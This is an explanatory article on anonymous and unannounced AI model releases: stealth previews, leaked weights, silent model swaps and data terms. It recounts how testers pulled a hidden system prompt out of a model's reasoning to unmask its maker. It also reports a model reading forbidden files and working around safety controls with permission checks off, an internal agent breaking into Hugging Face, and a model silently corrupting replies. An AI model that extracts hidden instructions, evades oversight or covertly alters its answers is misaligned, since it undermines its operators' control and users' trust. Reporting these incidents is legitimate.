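# Secret and unannounced AI model releases: how they are done, how to judge them, and how they compare with staged release

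## What counts as a secret or unannounced release

In a secret or unannounced release, people outside the company that built an artificial intelligence (AI) model get access to it without knowing what it is, who made it, or that it has replaced an older one. AI companies, often called labs, normally announce an important model with a name, a date and a report of tests. But labs have also offered models under code names on public websites, posted files for download without explanation, and swapped the model inside a product that people were already using. Sometimes a model's files leak without the lab's consent.

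### Models, weights and checkpoints

Most models released this way are language models, which take in text (and often images) and produce text in reply, but some are image or video generators. A model's behavior comes from its weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the output is what the lab wants. GLM-5.3-Flash, which the Chinese lab Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) released in 2026, has 320 billion weights, according to the news site TechNode. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and powerful enough computers can run and modify the model.

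Labs save the weights at intervals during training, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 calls checkpoints "snapshots" and mentions that a version without any safeguards also exists during training. A test result therefore applies to the checkpoint tested, which may not be the one the public gets.

Names can also mislead when two models have the same weights, as Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 do. Fable has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity, and Anthropic offers it to everyone. Only vetted people and organizations get direct access to Mythos. To know which model they are using, people therefore need to know both the weights and the controls around them.

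### Hosted access and downloads

A lab can give access to a model in two ways. It can keep the weights on its own servers and let people send requests through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which other software uses to send requests. Or it can publish the weights as files for anyone to download. Some labs do both. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023), a study of copyright and AI, gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that Stability AI offered through a web application and as a download.

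A lab keeps more control over a model it hosts than over one it releases for download. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that hosted access lets the lab watch for misuse, limit the number of requests and cut off a user. The lab can also withdraw the model altogether, for example by ending a test under a code name the same afternoon. It can do none of this once people have downloaded the weights. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a lab can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. If the lab later repairs an open model, the repair reaches only those who choose to install it.

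People who can download a model may still lack the hardware to run it. When the Chinese lab Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, it offered hosted access immediately and released the weights eleven days later, but it recommended at least 64 AI chips to run them. Commey (2026) cites this case in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* to argue that a downloadable model is still far from usable for people without such equipment.

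### The usual order of an announced release

In an announced release of a powerful hosted model, the developer typically tests the model internally, has outsiders test it, publishes a system card, announces the model and then opens access. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows most of this sequence.

The lab first tests what the model can do and what harm it could cause. For Astra, OpenAI combined automated tests with expert assessments and concluded that the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. Astra was the first model to reach the level of cyber capability that OpenAI calls "Critical". OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release for several weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. The public often hears nothing at this stage, but OpenAI's *Path to Astra*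 (2026) disclosed both the finding and the delay two days before the launch.

Outside testers may then get early access. Anthropic ran most of its tests of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 in-house, but it also had external evaluators try different versions of the model, and it says their findings informed its decision to launch. One outside partner saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach. Published results like this let the public check the lab's own account. In Britain, this check depends on the labs' consent, because the government's AI Security Institute has no legal power to make companies share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the institute would not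 get to test new models from either company. An announced model can therefore reach the public without the institute's testing, and this does not make its release secret.

The results go into a system card, the lab's report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and includes unfavorable findings, such as that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. The public learns from a card what the lab looked for, what it found and which risks it accepted, though the lab chooses the tests and writes the card itself.

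The announcement gives the model a public name and identifies its maker. It may also state terms. For example, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the prices, explains that the two names cover one underlying model and describes how organizations can apply for the less restricted form. Without a public name, a customer has trouble connecting a test score, a complaint or a legal duty with the model that answered the request.

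Access comes last, and often in steps. Astra went first to a limited set of organizations, and paying ChatGPT users and developers were to get access "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Once people can use the model, they can compare its behavior with what the lab promised.

In practice, the last three steps tend to happen at the same time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on Astra's release day, refers readers to the full system card. For other models, the steps are far apart. OpenAI released the weights of the largest GPT-2 model 264 days after the announcement. Commey therefore recommends recording four dates for every model: when the lab announced it, when hosted access began, when the weights became available, and when a given group of users could use it. These dates also help identify an unannounced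 release, because access or the weights will come before the announcement.

### Four departures from the usual order

An anonymous preview lets the public use a model under a code name without being told who made it. Platforms call such a model a "stealth model". For example, a free model called Ox Alpha appeared on August 20, 2026, with no maker's name, and Z.ai later confirmed that it was GLM-5.3-Flash. The reveal is the maker's statement that a code-named model was its own.

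Previews of this kind usually run on a third party's website. Some run on an arena, where visitors enter a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes are used to rank the models. LMSYS, the group behind a well-known arena, said in 2024 that it had worked with several developers to let its community try unreleased models and checkpoints, including one listed as gpt2-chatbot, according to Axios' *Magical mystery chatbot is likely from OpenAI* (2024). Other previews run on a gateway, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models through a single interface. Ox Alpha ran on the gateway OpenRouter, whose listing, *Ox Alpha* (2026), describes the model as developed and operated by another party, with OpenRouter only routing requests to it.

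In one kind of unannounced release, a lab posts a model's weights on a public site before explaining them. In March 2025, for example, the Chinese lab DeepSeek uploaded a new version of its V3 model to Hugging Face, a site that hosts model files, with an empty description page.

Leaked weights are model files that become public without the maker's permission. Solaiman recounts that Stability AI meant to offer Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but the weights leaked 12 days after hosted access began. Meta's language model LLaMA leaked the following year.

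In a silent change, a company replaces or alters the model behind a product or an interface name without telling users. Early in 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot ran on GPT-4 for about five weeks before either Microsoft or OpenAI named the model.

What people are missing differs from case to case:

| Kind of release | Maker | Existence | Version | Test results | Who lacks the facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
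| Anonymous preview | Hidden | Public, under a code name | Hidden | Usually hidden | Users and the wider public; the host can know the maker |
| Weights posted without an announcement | Usually plain from the account that posted them | Public to anyone who finds the files | Often no more than a file name | Missing, at least at first | Everyone outside the lab, including those who download the files |
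| Leaked weights | Often known, but hard to confirm | Sometimes public before the leak | Uncertain, since a copy may be incomplete or altered | Public only if the maker had already published them | People who download the files; the maker cannot tell who has copies |
| Silent change | Known | Hidden if the new model is itself unannounced | Hidden | Missing for the new version | Users, and developers who build on the model |

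An anonymous preview is only partly secret. Under OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement*, the gateway may withhold a maker's name from users at the maker's request. The agreement does not require a reveal or set a date for one. On OpenRouter's *Stealth* page, a model called Crouton Alpha, listed on November 3, 2026, carries the same anonymous-provider notice that Ox Alpha once did. Hiding the maker also hides who receives users' data. While Ox Alpha was anonymous, its provider kept users' prompts, and The Next Web's *A free AI model is winning over developers* observed that nobody knew whose servers the model ran on.

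Outsiders can sometimes identify an anonymous model's maker before it is announced. One clue is the tokenizer, which cuts text into the units a model reads. One model family might keep a long word whole where another splits it into three pieces, and the difference can show up in how a service counts a request's length. Before Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was its own, developers' favorite guess was a model from its GLM family, partly because of similarities in the tokenizer, according to *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 极客公园.

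It is harder to define what counts as a silent change. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude Fable 5 would interfere with some requests related to AI research in ways the user would not see, and estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. The software developer Simon Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and Anthropic dropped the policy after an outcry from researchers (Willison, 2026). The policy itself was not secret, but it counts as a silent change to individual answers because users could not tell which ones it had affected.

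### Choice, accident and theft

A lab that runs an anonymous preview has decided to hide something. A silent change is also the lab's own act, but the lab may not have meant to conceal it, since staff may have thought the update too small to mention. Posted weights are more ambiguous, because a planned quiet upload can look the same from outside as a file that somebody published too early by mistake.

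Leaks happen without the lab's consent, but not all of them involve a break-in. When a lab sends weights to selected researchers, any one of them can pass the files on, so Solaiman considers restricted downloads unreliable as a technical barrier, though still of some use. An intruder may also copy the files from the lab's servers, or an employee may take them. The route matters for assigning blame and fixing the weak point. Copies stay in circulation whether the lab published the weights, lost them or had them stolen, so the route doesn't make them any easier to recall.

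### Release and use inside the lab

A release begins when people outside the lab, other than testers working under an agreement with it, can use the model or hold its weights, whether or not they know what they have. An unnamed model inside a public search engine counts as released. A model that only the lab's staff use is not released, even if it does a large share of their work. Solaiman calls such a system "fully closed" and notes that, at the extreme, only a select group within the company knows it exists.

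Use inside the lab still carries risks. According to the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), risks now emerge earlier, during development. Before letting its own staff use Astra-class models, OpenAI ran an alignment evaluation on them, which tests whether a model acts as its developers intend. Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1 and found that in rare cases, fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety controls or launched helper programs with permission checks switched off.

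A model can also affect outsiders who have no access to it. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into parts of its systems. OpenAI's investigation, which Commey summarizes, found that the main driver was IM1, a research model that OpenAI used only internally and was running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity test. OpenAI had not released IM1 in any of the four ways above.

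## How an anonymous preview is run

In an anonymous preview, a lab offers an unreleased model through a host that the public already uses. The lab and host decide together which version to test, where, under what name and on what terms. They also have to remove details that would identify the lab, and hosts have repeatedly missed some.

### Choosing a checkpoint, a channel and a name

The lab first picks one or more checkpoints to test. Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, which ran on OpenRouter in April 2025, were both early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The programming software maker 16x Engineer compared scores on a long-text test and found that the finished GPT-4.1 was closer to Optimus than to Quasar. People who had spent a week judging Quasar had therefore judged a slightly different model from the one OpenAI later sold.

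In an anonymous test, a lab doesn't have to use the version it plans to release. Arena, which LMSYS started as Chatbot Arena, asks for a written promise that the tested and released versions are identical only when a lab wants a place on the public leaderboard before launch. Under Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the lab must then also announce the early access publicly, let visitors chat with the model directly, release it within two weeks of the score and keep it available for at least 30 days. An anonymous test has none of these conditions, but the lab gets its score privately.

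The channel determines what kind of use the lab sees. Votes on an arena show how the model compares with rivals, mostly on short exchanges. On a gateway, developers can connect their own programs to the model and give it long documents or days of work. A coding tool reads a developer's files, sends parts of them to a model and carries out the changes the model proposes. It gives the lab the most realistic work and the most private material.

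A preview can use several channels at once. Ox Alpha ran on OpenRouter and soon also in OpenCode, an open-source coding tool. Alibaba instead used the Video Arena of the testing firm Artificial Analysis to preview its video generator HappyHorse in the spring of 2026. According to 极客公园, the model appeared there without a company name and rose to first place, and Alibaba claimed it a few days later.

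The model then needs a code name, and Arena gives each anonymous model its own label, which keeps votes for different versions separate. OpenRouter's staff came up with "Quasar" and "Optimus" themselves, reportedly with GPT-4.5's help on the first, according to the coding-tool company Roo Code's blog post *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider* (2025). Later names on OpenRouter followed the same pattern. Pony Alpha, Hunter Alpha and Elephant Alpha arrived in February, March and April 2026, and turned out to be early versions of models from Z.ai, Xiaomi and Ant Group.

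Some code names are misleading. In 2024, a model called gpt2-chatbot appeared that was far more capable than GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in 2019.

### The gpt2-chatbot case

By April 29, 2024, gpt2-chatbot was in the arena with no documentation and no named maker. In *My notes on gpt2-chatbot*, Willison (2024) judged its answers comparable to GPT-4 Turbo's, and sometimes better. GPT-4 Turbo was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time. Visitors could pick gpt2-chatbot from a menu and talk to it directly, though a user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Mystery model popped up on lmsys gpt2-chatbot* warned of a limit of eight requests a day. Willison found the secrecy "both entertaining and infuriating", because many people were testing the model without even knowing how much text it could take in.

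Users soon got the model to repeat what looked like its system prompt, the instructions that a developer or host places ahead of a conversation. The text described the model as ChatGPT, trained by OpenAI, with knowledge up to November 2023. If the text was genuine, the testers had hidden OpenAI's name on the website but left it in the instructions. But Willison pointed out that a system prompt may contain false information. Andrew Gao, a Stanford student quoted by VentureBeat, added that many models are trained on conversations with OpenAI's chatbots and then name OpenAI as their maker even if another developer built them.

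OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, encouraged the guessing on April 29 by posting that he had "a soft spot for gpt2". LMSYS took the model offline the next day, blaming unexpectedly high traffic and a shortage of capacity, and told users to wait for a broader release. On May 1 Altman told an audience at Harvard that the model was not GPT-4.5, and OpenAI declined to comment further, according to Axios.

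On Sunday, May 5, Altman posted the phrase "im-a-good-gpt2-chatbot". The following night two new models joined the arena, one with that name and the other called im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot. Quartz reported that visitors could no longer choose them from the menu, but had to enter a question in the arena's "battle" mode and hope that one of them came up. This made the models much harder to examine, because someone with ten test questions might get the same model only once.

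Under LMSYS's written policy for anonymous tests, updated on May 31 (LMSYS, 2024), the arena added a model under an anonymous label and kept it in testing until its rating settled or the developer withdrew it. LMSYS then gave the developer the rating and up to 20% of the votes, and removed the model. If the developer launched the model during the test, the arena switched to its procedure for public models. LMSYS also published a share of its voting data, but labeled a model "anonymous" in that data if it had never been on the leaderboard. A developer could therefore test a model, dislike the result and drop it without the public learning whose it was.

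Arena's 2026 policy keeps these steps and now requires at least 1,000 votes for a rating. Votes can come in quickly. In August 2024 OpenAI tested another model there as "anonymous-chatbot" and collected more than 11,000 in about a week, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI knocks Gemini off the top of chatbot leaderboard* (2024). The policy also requires at least one model in every battle to be public. Arena shares users' conversations with the maker after running software that removes personal data. A later version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, has the same rules for anonymous tests.

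An error message ended the uncertainty about who had made gpt2-chatbot. The arena's servers passed visitors' requests to the model, and they sent more than its host system permitted. That system returned a 429 error ("too many requests"), and the text reached a user. Willison (2024), in *gpt2-chatbot confirmed as OpenAI*, reported on May 8 that the message contained details of OpenAI's platform. The sample error message in OpenAI's *How to handle rate limits* includes the model's name, the customer's organization number, the exact limit and OpenAI's support address.

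The error was much better evidence than the model's own account of itself because it came from OpenAI's servers. It identified the servers rather than the model's developer, but customers could run only OpenAI's models and fine-tuned versions of them on OpenAI's platform. On May 13, OpenAI released GPT-4o, and its researcher William Fedus wrote on X that the company had been testing a version in the arena as im-also-a-good-gpt2-chatbot.

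### Writing a system prompt that hides the maker

Ox Alpha's system prompt in August 2026 was 56 words long, according to *Ox Alpha is GLM*, a blog post by the search-marketing agency DEJAN. If a user asked about the model's maker, identity or capabilities, the prompt instructed the model to call itself "ox-alpha", from "an undisclosed organization", and never to identify itself as any other model.

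DEJAN got around this in two steps. Its staff first asked the model how many words were in the previous message, which was the system prompt. To count them, the model copied out the full prompt in its reasoning, the working text that some models produce before an answer. DEJAN could read that text.

The staff then sent the prompt back to the model as a user message. A model gives more weight to instructions in its system prompt than to the same words from a user. This time, the model treated the instructions as a user's attempt to give it a false identity, refused to follow them, and identified itself as GLM, made by Z.ai.

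This answer alone would have been weak evidence, for the reason Gao gave about gpt2-chatbot, but Z.ai later confirmed it. A lab could make the trick harder by hiding the model's reasoning from users. It could also train the preview version to identify itself only by its code name, but then the version people tested would differ a little more from the one the lab planned to release.

### Hiding the technical traces

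A gateway has to conceal more than an arena does because developers receive the server's full response, while arena visitors normally see only the text of an answer. The full response includes identification numbers, a count of the tokens (units of text) used and, when something fails, an error message in the provider's own format.

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI offered OpenRouter an unreleased model to trial, and OpenRouter had about 24 hours between getting approval and going live. Tovan, an OpenRouter employee, described the work in an April 16 interview on Roo Code's podcast *Office Hours*, and worried that OpenRouter would "leak it ourselves and ruin this opportunity". Roo Code (2025) quoted the main passages of the interview in its blog post.

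The team disguised the format of error messages, which would have prevented a repeat of the gpt2-chatbot leak. It also replaced the IDs attached to the model's messages. OpenAI's IDs begin with "chatcmpl-", which developers who use its API would recognize. Roo Code's post has a longer checklist that includes tokenization and the format of tool calls, but Tovan mentioned only the errors, the IDs and "a couple of things here and there". OpenRouter's announcements confirm the dates and the model's identity but don't describe the technical work, so this account of it relies on the interview.

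OpenRouter announced Quasar Alpha on April 3. It was the first time the gateway had let all its users try such a model before its public release, according to OpenRouter's *“Stealth” model* (2025). Within days, Kilo Code's *Quasar Alpha*, a post by another coding-tool company, listed five signs that the model came from OpenAI. Three of them were traces in the interface:

- Tool calls had IDs in OpenAI's format. A tool call is a model's request for other software to do something, such as open a file, and the ID matches the result to the request.
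- Messages could include a "name" field, which Kilo Code found only at OpenAI and xAI.
- OpenRouter's record of each request still showed an "upstream" ID of the kind OpenAI generates.

The other two were a developer's screenshot and a statistical analysis that grouped Quasar with OpenAI's models. Kilo Code allowed that somebody might instead have been trying very hard to imitate OpenAI's interface.

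The upstream ID survived even though OpenRouter had set out to change the IDs. Tool-call IDs are harder to disguise because the user's program sends them back with the results. A gateway that replaced an ID would have to restore the original each time, and a mistake would break the user's program.

Tovan said that "the nerdier people in the AI scene" could also recognize the model from its tokenization, a method developers later used on Ox Alpha. OpenRouter expected people to post such findings on Twitter and went ahead anyway. The trial was due to last about two weeks, and the team mainly wanted to avoid being the source of a leak. A lab that needs real secrecy should probably not use a public gateway.

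### Setting the price, limits and data terms

OpenRouter's stealth models are free. Under its stealth agreement, users get access in exchange for their content, which includes both what they send and what the model returns.

The lab and host can still limit how much each person uses. OpenRouter applied its ordinary limits on free use to Cypher Alpha, a preview from July 2025. Limits on input length also matter, especially to programmers. Ox Alpha could take in 1,048,576 tokens at once, enough for a large software project. Union Alpha, which appeared on OpenRouter on September 16, 2026, could take in a quarter as much, according to AI前线's *神秘模型 Union Alpha 突袭*.

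The data terms vary from one preview to the next:

| Preview | Listed | Maker, as users saw it | Does the maker keep prompts? | May it train on them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | April 2025 | An unnamed lab | Yes | It may use them to improve the model |
| Cypher Alpha | July 2025 | "Cypher Labs", an invented company | Yes | Yes |
| Ox Alpha | August 2026 | An anonymous third party | Yes | No |
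| Union Alpha | September 2026 | An anonymous third party | No, according to OpenCode | No, according to OpenCode |

OpenRouter went beyond withholding a name when it presented Cypher Alpha as a release from Cypher Labs, a company that its announcement, *New Stealth Model* (2025), called "a fictional provider". A developer who missed the announcement and saw only the model's name and supposed maker in a menu might have taken Cypher Labs for a small startup.

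Accounts of how Ox Alpha handled user data conflicted. According to its OpenRouter listing, the provider kept prompts and answers but did not train on them. Some coverage described the preview as having "zero data retention", which means that the provider does not routinely store prompts and answers after processing them. Both claims can't be true of the same service, but they may have described different routes to the model. OpenCode also offered Ox Alpha, and a month later it promised zero retention for Union Alpha. The terms that apply to a user are those of the service they send requests through.

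Even if a provider is barred from training on users' prompts, a stored prompt can still leak, and the provider's staff may be able to read it.

### OpenRouter's stealth terms

Besides the individual listings, OpenRouter has a general stealth agreement, separate from its main terms, which people accept by using a stealth model. OpenRouter added a reference to the agreement in its main terms in July 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *OpenRouter Terms of Service* (2026), and last updated the agreement on September 14.

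Under this agreement, OpenRouter may collect what users send and receive, and share it with the unnamed provider. If a model is listed as training on user content, the provider logs and keeps all of it. Any personal data in a prompt also goes to the provider. The only remedy under the agreement for people who do not want a provider to train on their content is not to use the model.

Users also grant OpenRouter a worldwide, perpetual and irrevocable license to their content. OpenRouter may copy, store, use and distribute the content to run and improve its own service, even when a stealth model's maker promises not to train on it. OpenRouter may also sublicense the content to the model's provider, but only if the listing discloses training. The provider may use the content only to train, evaluate and improve that model, and may not license it to anyone else.

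Because the license is irrevocable, users cannot withdraw it once the model's developer is revealed. If a company sends code to a stealth model and then learns that a direct competitor made it, the company can stop using the model, but the license still covers the code it has already sent.

OpenRouter hides who its users are. It labels their content with a hashed identifier, a code computed from a user's details that should not reveal them, and its contracts forbid providers from trying to work out who a user is. But these measures don't remove identifying details from the content itself. Source code often contains developers' names, email addresses and the addresses of internal servers, and one such line could identify the company.

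The agreement forbids users to submit certain data, including health and financial information, data about children under 13, and anything else that the law classes as sensitive or restricts from distribution. Users must also guarantee that they have the rights and permissions needed to share what they submit. If an employee pastes in a customer's records, the provider still receives them, and the employee's company has broken the agreement.

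Users may not "publicly disseminate confidential technical information regarding the performance" of a stealth model either. The agreement does not define "confidential", so the ban could cover only facts that a user learned in confidence from OpenRouter or the lab, or it could extend to the user's own test results. In practice people publish such results freely. One team posted that Union Alpha had passed 136 of the team's 157 tests, and AI前线 reprinted the score. Still, a company that wants to publish a comparison should ask OpenRouter first, because OpenRouter can suspend users if it suspects a breach or if the unnamed provider asks it to.

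### Watching the traffic and ending the test

Once the preview is running, the lab and host watch how people use it. OpenRouter logged all of Quasar Alpha's prompts and answers so that it and OpenAI could study them, and asked for comments in a thread on the chat service Discord. According to Kilo Code, Quasar was OpenRouter's most used model for programming for several days in a row. OpenRouter also publishes which applications send a model the most requests. For Quasar, these included the coding tools Roo Code and Cline, which suggests many people used it inside programming software.

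Heavy use of a free model is weak evidence of its quality. Union Alpha handled about 2 billion tokens on its first day and more than 100 billion soon afterwards. OpenRouter called it "frontier-level" but published no test scores. Such traffic mostly gives the lab a large supply of realistic requests and failures.

OpenRouter's agreement lets it end a test by removing the stealth model, with or without notice, at the provider's request or by its own choice.

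The Quasar test ended when OpenAI launched GPT-4.1 on April 14, 2025. Willison (2025) wrote that the OpenAI presenter Michelle Pokrass "let slip" the code name Quasar during the launch broadcast. OpenRouter's *Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha Reveal* (2025) confirmed it and announced the immediate shutdown of both free models. Further requests to them returned a 404 ("not found") error. OpenRouter chose not to redirect these requests to GPT-4.1, which cost $2 per million input tokens and $8 per million output tokens, because users would have received unexpected bills.

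This protected users' budgets, but any software that relied on the free names stopped working that day unless it had a fallback. After a reveal, OpenRouter may keep a note on the old page that links the code name to the finished model, as it has done for Pony, Hunter and Elephant Alpha. People can use these notes to match their old test results to a product, but not to tell how much the lab changed the model between the preview and the finished version.

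### What to check before sending code to an unnamed provider

A company should first check whether it has the right to send the code. Its contracts with customers may forbid sharing their material with outsiders, or require it to name every business that handles their data, which it cannot do when the model's developer is anonymous. OpenRouter's agreement also bars people from using stealth models on behalf of a third party, except where it expressly permits this. A consultancy that works on clients' software should ask OpenRouter whether its use is allowed, and get the answer in writing, before it tries a stealth model.

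Next, the company needs to know the data terms for the exact service its developers will use, including whether the provider keeps prompts, for how long, and whether it trains on them. Neither Ox Alpha's listing nor the stealth agreement gave the provider a deadline for deleting data. Some providers add their own terms, which the agreement also makes binding.

OpenRouter's settings can enforce part of a company's policy. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), an article from the privacy group anoni.net, developers can set `provider.zdr` to true so that requests go only to services with zero retention. They can also change `provider.data_collection` from "allow" to "deny", which excludes providers that may store data. The account setting that turns off training is weaker, because it still allows providers that store prompts without training on them. Ox Alpha's only provider retained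 prompts, so either of the stricter settings should have blocked the model, which makes them a useful safeguard against an employee choosing a stealth model by accident.

But these settings depend on providers keeping their word, and in November 2026 it emerged that some had not. Over several months, researchers at the security company Dragos had sent about two million test prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained a unique web address and a fake key to an empty Amazon cloud account. When somebody tried a key, the researchers could tell which prompt that person had read.

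The researchers concluded that intruders had broken into at least three providers, none of which knew until Dragos told them. Some of the stolen prompts had carried a request for zero retention, but such a request doesn't help when the attacker is already inside, according to a line quoted in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026).

According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), OpenRouter removed three providers and withdrew the zero-retention label from 125 endpoints, the entry points through which providers offer particular models. OpenRouter had found no sign of a break-in at the company itself. It had not named the three providers by December 1.

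The Chinese lab MiniMax admitted to a failure that involved no intruder. Its security software had copied web addresses out of some forwarded requests and automatically opened some of them, even when the user had asked for zero retention. MiniMax switched the software off for the routes it had identified and deleted the addresses. Customers can complain to MiniMax or stop buying from it, but if the provider were anonymous, they would have to rely on OpenRouter to pursue the matter.

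Companies can use the researchers' method too. Dragos advises developers to put fake credentials into what they send and to treat any use of them as a security incident. Any use shows that somebody read the material, but a lack of use is much weaker evidence that nobody did, because a thief may copy the code and ignore the key.

Developers are safest assuming that anything they send to an unnamed provider may become public. They should first remove real passwords, access keys and private web addresses from the project. Leaving these out of the typed request is not enough with a coding tool, which may open configuration files by itself and send what it finds. A separate copy of the project without any secrets is safer, and public code or an invented exercise is safer still. If a real key gets through, their company should cancel it immediately. The company should also keep the preview out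 of any product that customers depend on, because OpenRouter can withdraw the model without warning.

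## Why labs test models anonymously

A free preview uses a lab's computing power and brings in no money, so the lab must expect some other benefit. Labs and hosts have mentioned honest opinions, realistic usage data and a chance to test the servers. Outside observers have also suggested publicity and a way into foreign markets. A lab could pursue all of these under its own name, so each one explains anonymous testing only if hiding the name helps the lab get it.

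### The Ox Alpha test

Ox Alpha broke the traffic records of both platforms that carried it. When it appeared on August 20, 2026, OpenCode offered a free week of "near-unlimited" use and said the unnamed provider could handle 100 trillion tokens a day, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Says Chinese Firm Is Behind Mysterious Model Ox Alpha* (2026). The Next Web reported that Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, tried it and called it "very impressive". On August 26, Z.ai said the model was its own in a post on X, *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*. In the same post, it linked to the weights and said the preview had run "entirely on Chinese AI chips".

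Press reports give different figures for how much people used the model. Z.ai reports 23.2 trillion tokens on OpenRouter and 43 trillion on OpenCode, or about 66 trillion in all. *智谱认领神秘模型“牛来”* (2026), from the Chinese financial outlet Caixin, gives the same OpenRouter figure but 44 trillion for OpenCode. Other outlets gave only a combined total. *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos* (2026), on the Spanish-language site of China.org.cn, gives more than 60 trillion, and *智谱新模型“牛来”跑在10万国产卡上* by 龙 (2026), on the financial site Wallstreetcn, gives more than 50 trillion after five days. These totals are consistent if the lower ones are rounded or come from earlier in the week.

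OpenCode gave a much larger number, 100 trillion tokens a day, as the provider's capacity. 龙 and the chip analysts at SemiAnalysis, whom the article quotes, mistakenly presented it as the model's traffic. Z.ai's totals work out at about 11 trillion tokens a day.

Yicai Global points out that even the correct totals don't show how many people used Ox Alpha, how many requests they made or how often the model completed a task. Coding tools raise token counts because they usually resend the whole conversation at every step. A tool that has loaded 200,000 tokens of a project and takes 50 steps to fix a bug can use 10 million tokens for one person.

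Other anonymous previews were much smaller:

| Code name | Maker and model | Channel | First seen | Time hidden | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasar Alpha | OpenAI, early GPT-4.1 | OpenRouter | April 3, 2025 | 11 days | To see how people judge a model without knowing its maker |
| nano-banana | Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | Arena | August 2025 | About two weeks | None reported |
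| Pony Alpha | Z.ai, early GLM-5 | OpenRouter | February 6, 2026 | 5 days | None reported |
| Hunter Alpha | Xiaomi, early MiMo-V2-Pro | OpenRouter | March 11, 2026 | At least a week | To improve the model |
| HappyHorse | Alibaba, video generator | Video Arena | Spring 2026 | Several days | None reported |
| Ox Alpha | Z.ai, GLM-5.3-Flash | OpenRouter, OpenCode | August 20, 2026 | 6 days | To gather broad, professional feedback |
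| Union Alpha | Unbiased, Pareto | OpenRouter, OpenCode | September 16, 2026 | At most 44 days | None reported |
| Space Bunny Alpha | MiniMax, M3.1 Flash | OpenRouter | September 23, 2026 | At most 37 days | None reported |
| Crouton Alpha | Not revealed | OpenRouter | November 3, 2026 | Not revealed | None reported |

The table leans toward successes, because labs can quietly drop a code name after a disappointing test.

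### Opinions without a brand name

The best-known reason comes from Alex Atallah, co-founder of OpenRouter. According to 极客公园, he recalled that OpenRouter and Quasar Alpha's developers wanted to see how people would use and rate the model without knowing who had made it. People may give a model from a respected company a second chance after a bad answer, and may not try one from a company they dislike. When the model has a code name, the developers trying it have to judge it first by its results.

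Alibaba entered its video generator in the Video Arena under the code name HappyHorse, mainly so that it could drop the model quietly if it did badly. HappyHorse overtook two well-known video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, before the public knew which company had made it. The votes would have been equally blind with Alibaba's name on the leaderboard, because the arena hides the names of all models until people have voted.

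A code name matters more on a gateway, where developers choose a model from a list and would otherwise see who made it. They still guess, and the guess can influence them as much as a name would. In March 2026 many developers suspected that Hunter Alpha was V4, DeepSeek's next big model. Reuters' *A mystery AI model has developers buzzing* (2026) reported that it had the same knowledge cutoff as DeepSeek's chatbot, and that its size and context length matched what Chinese media expected of V4. Umur Ozkul, an independent tester, disagreed, and the model turned out to be from Xiaomi, a phone maker. Some people had been judging it as a possible DeepSeek flagship for at least a week.

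AI前线 reported that some users thought Union Alpha wrote like GPT, while others took it for a GLM model. According to OpenRouter, it was Pareto, from a company called Unbiased. A small company probably gains from this kind of mistake, because developers are more likely to try a model that might be OpenAI's than one they know is from Unbiased.

Ox Alpha's users disagreed about who had made it. After the reveal, one of them wrote in the Hugging Face discussion *Is this Ox Alpha?* that they had used it for extensive coding work and "thought it was GLM 5.5". They had the wrong version but the right lab, so they had judged the model with Z.ai's brand in mind. Others suspected Microsoft. When Z.ai read a complaint or a compliment, it could not tell which company the writer had in mind.

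Price also affects how people judge a model, and developers may forgive mistakes in a free model that they wouldn't accept in a paid one. Nabil Haouam, an engineer who builds AI agents, told Reuters that Hunter Alpha stood out for combining reasoning and a million-token context with free access, since most leading models with that much context are expensive to use heavily.

A lab could measure how much its name affects ratings by offering the same model at the same price to two randomly chosen groups and telling only one group who made it. A public preview without the lab's official brand has no such comparison group. It also makes users curious about who made the model and lets them use it for free, so nobody can separate the effects of the missing brand, the curiosity and the price.

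### Data from real work

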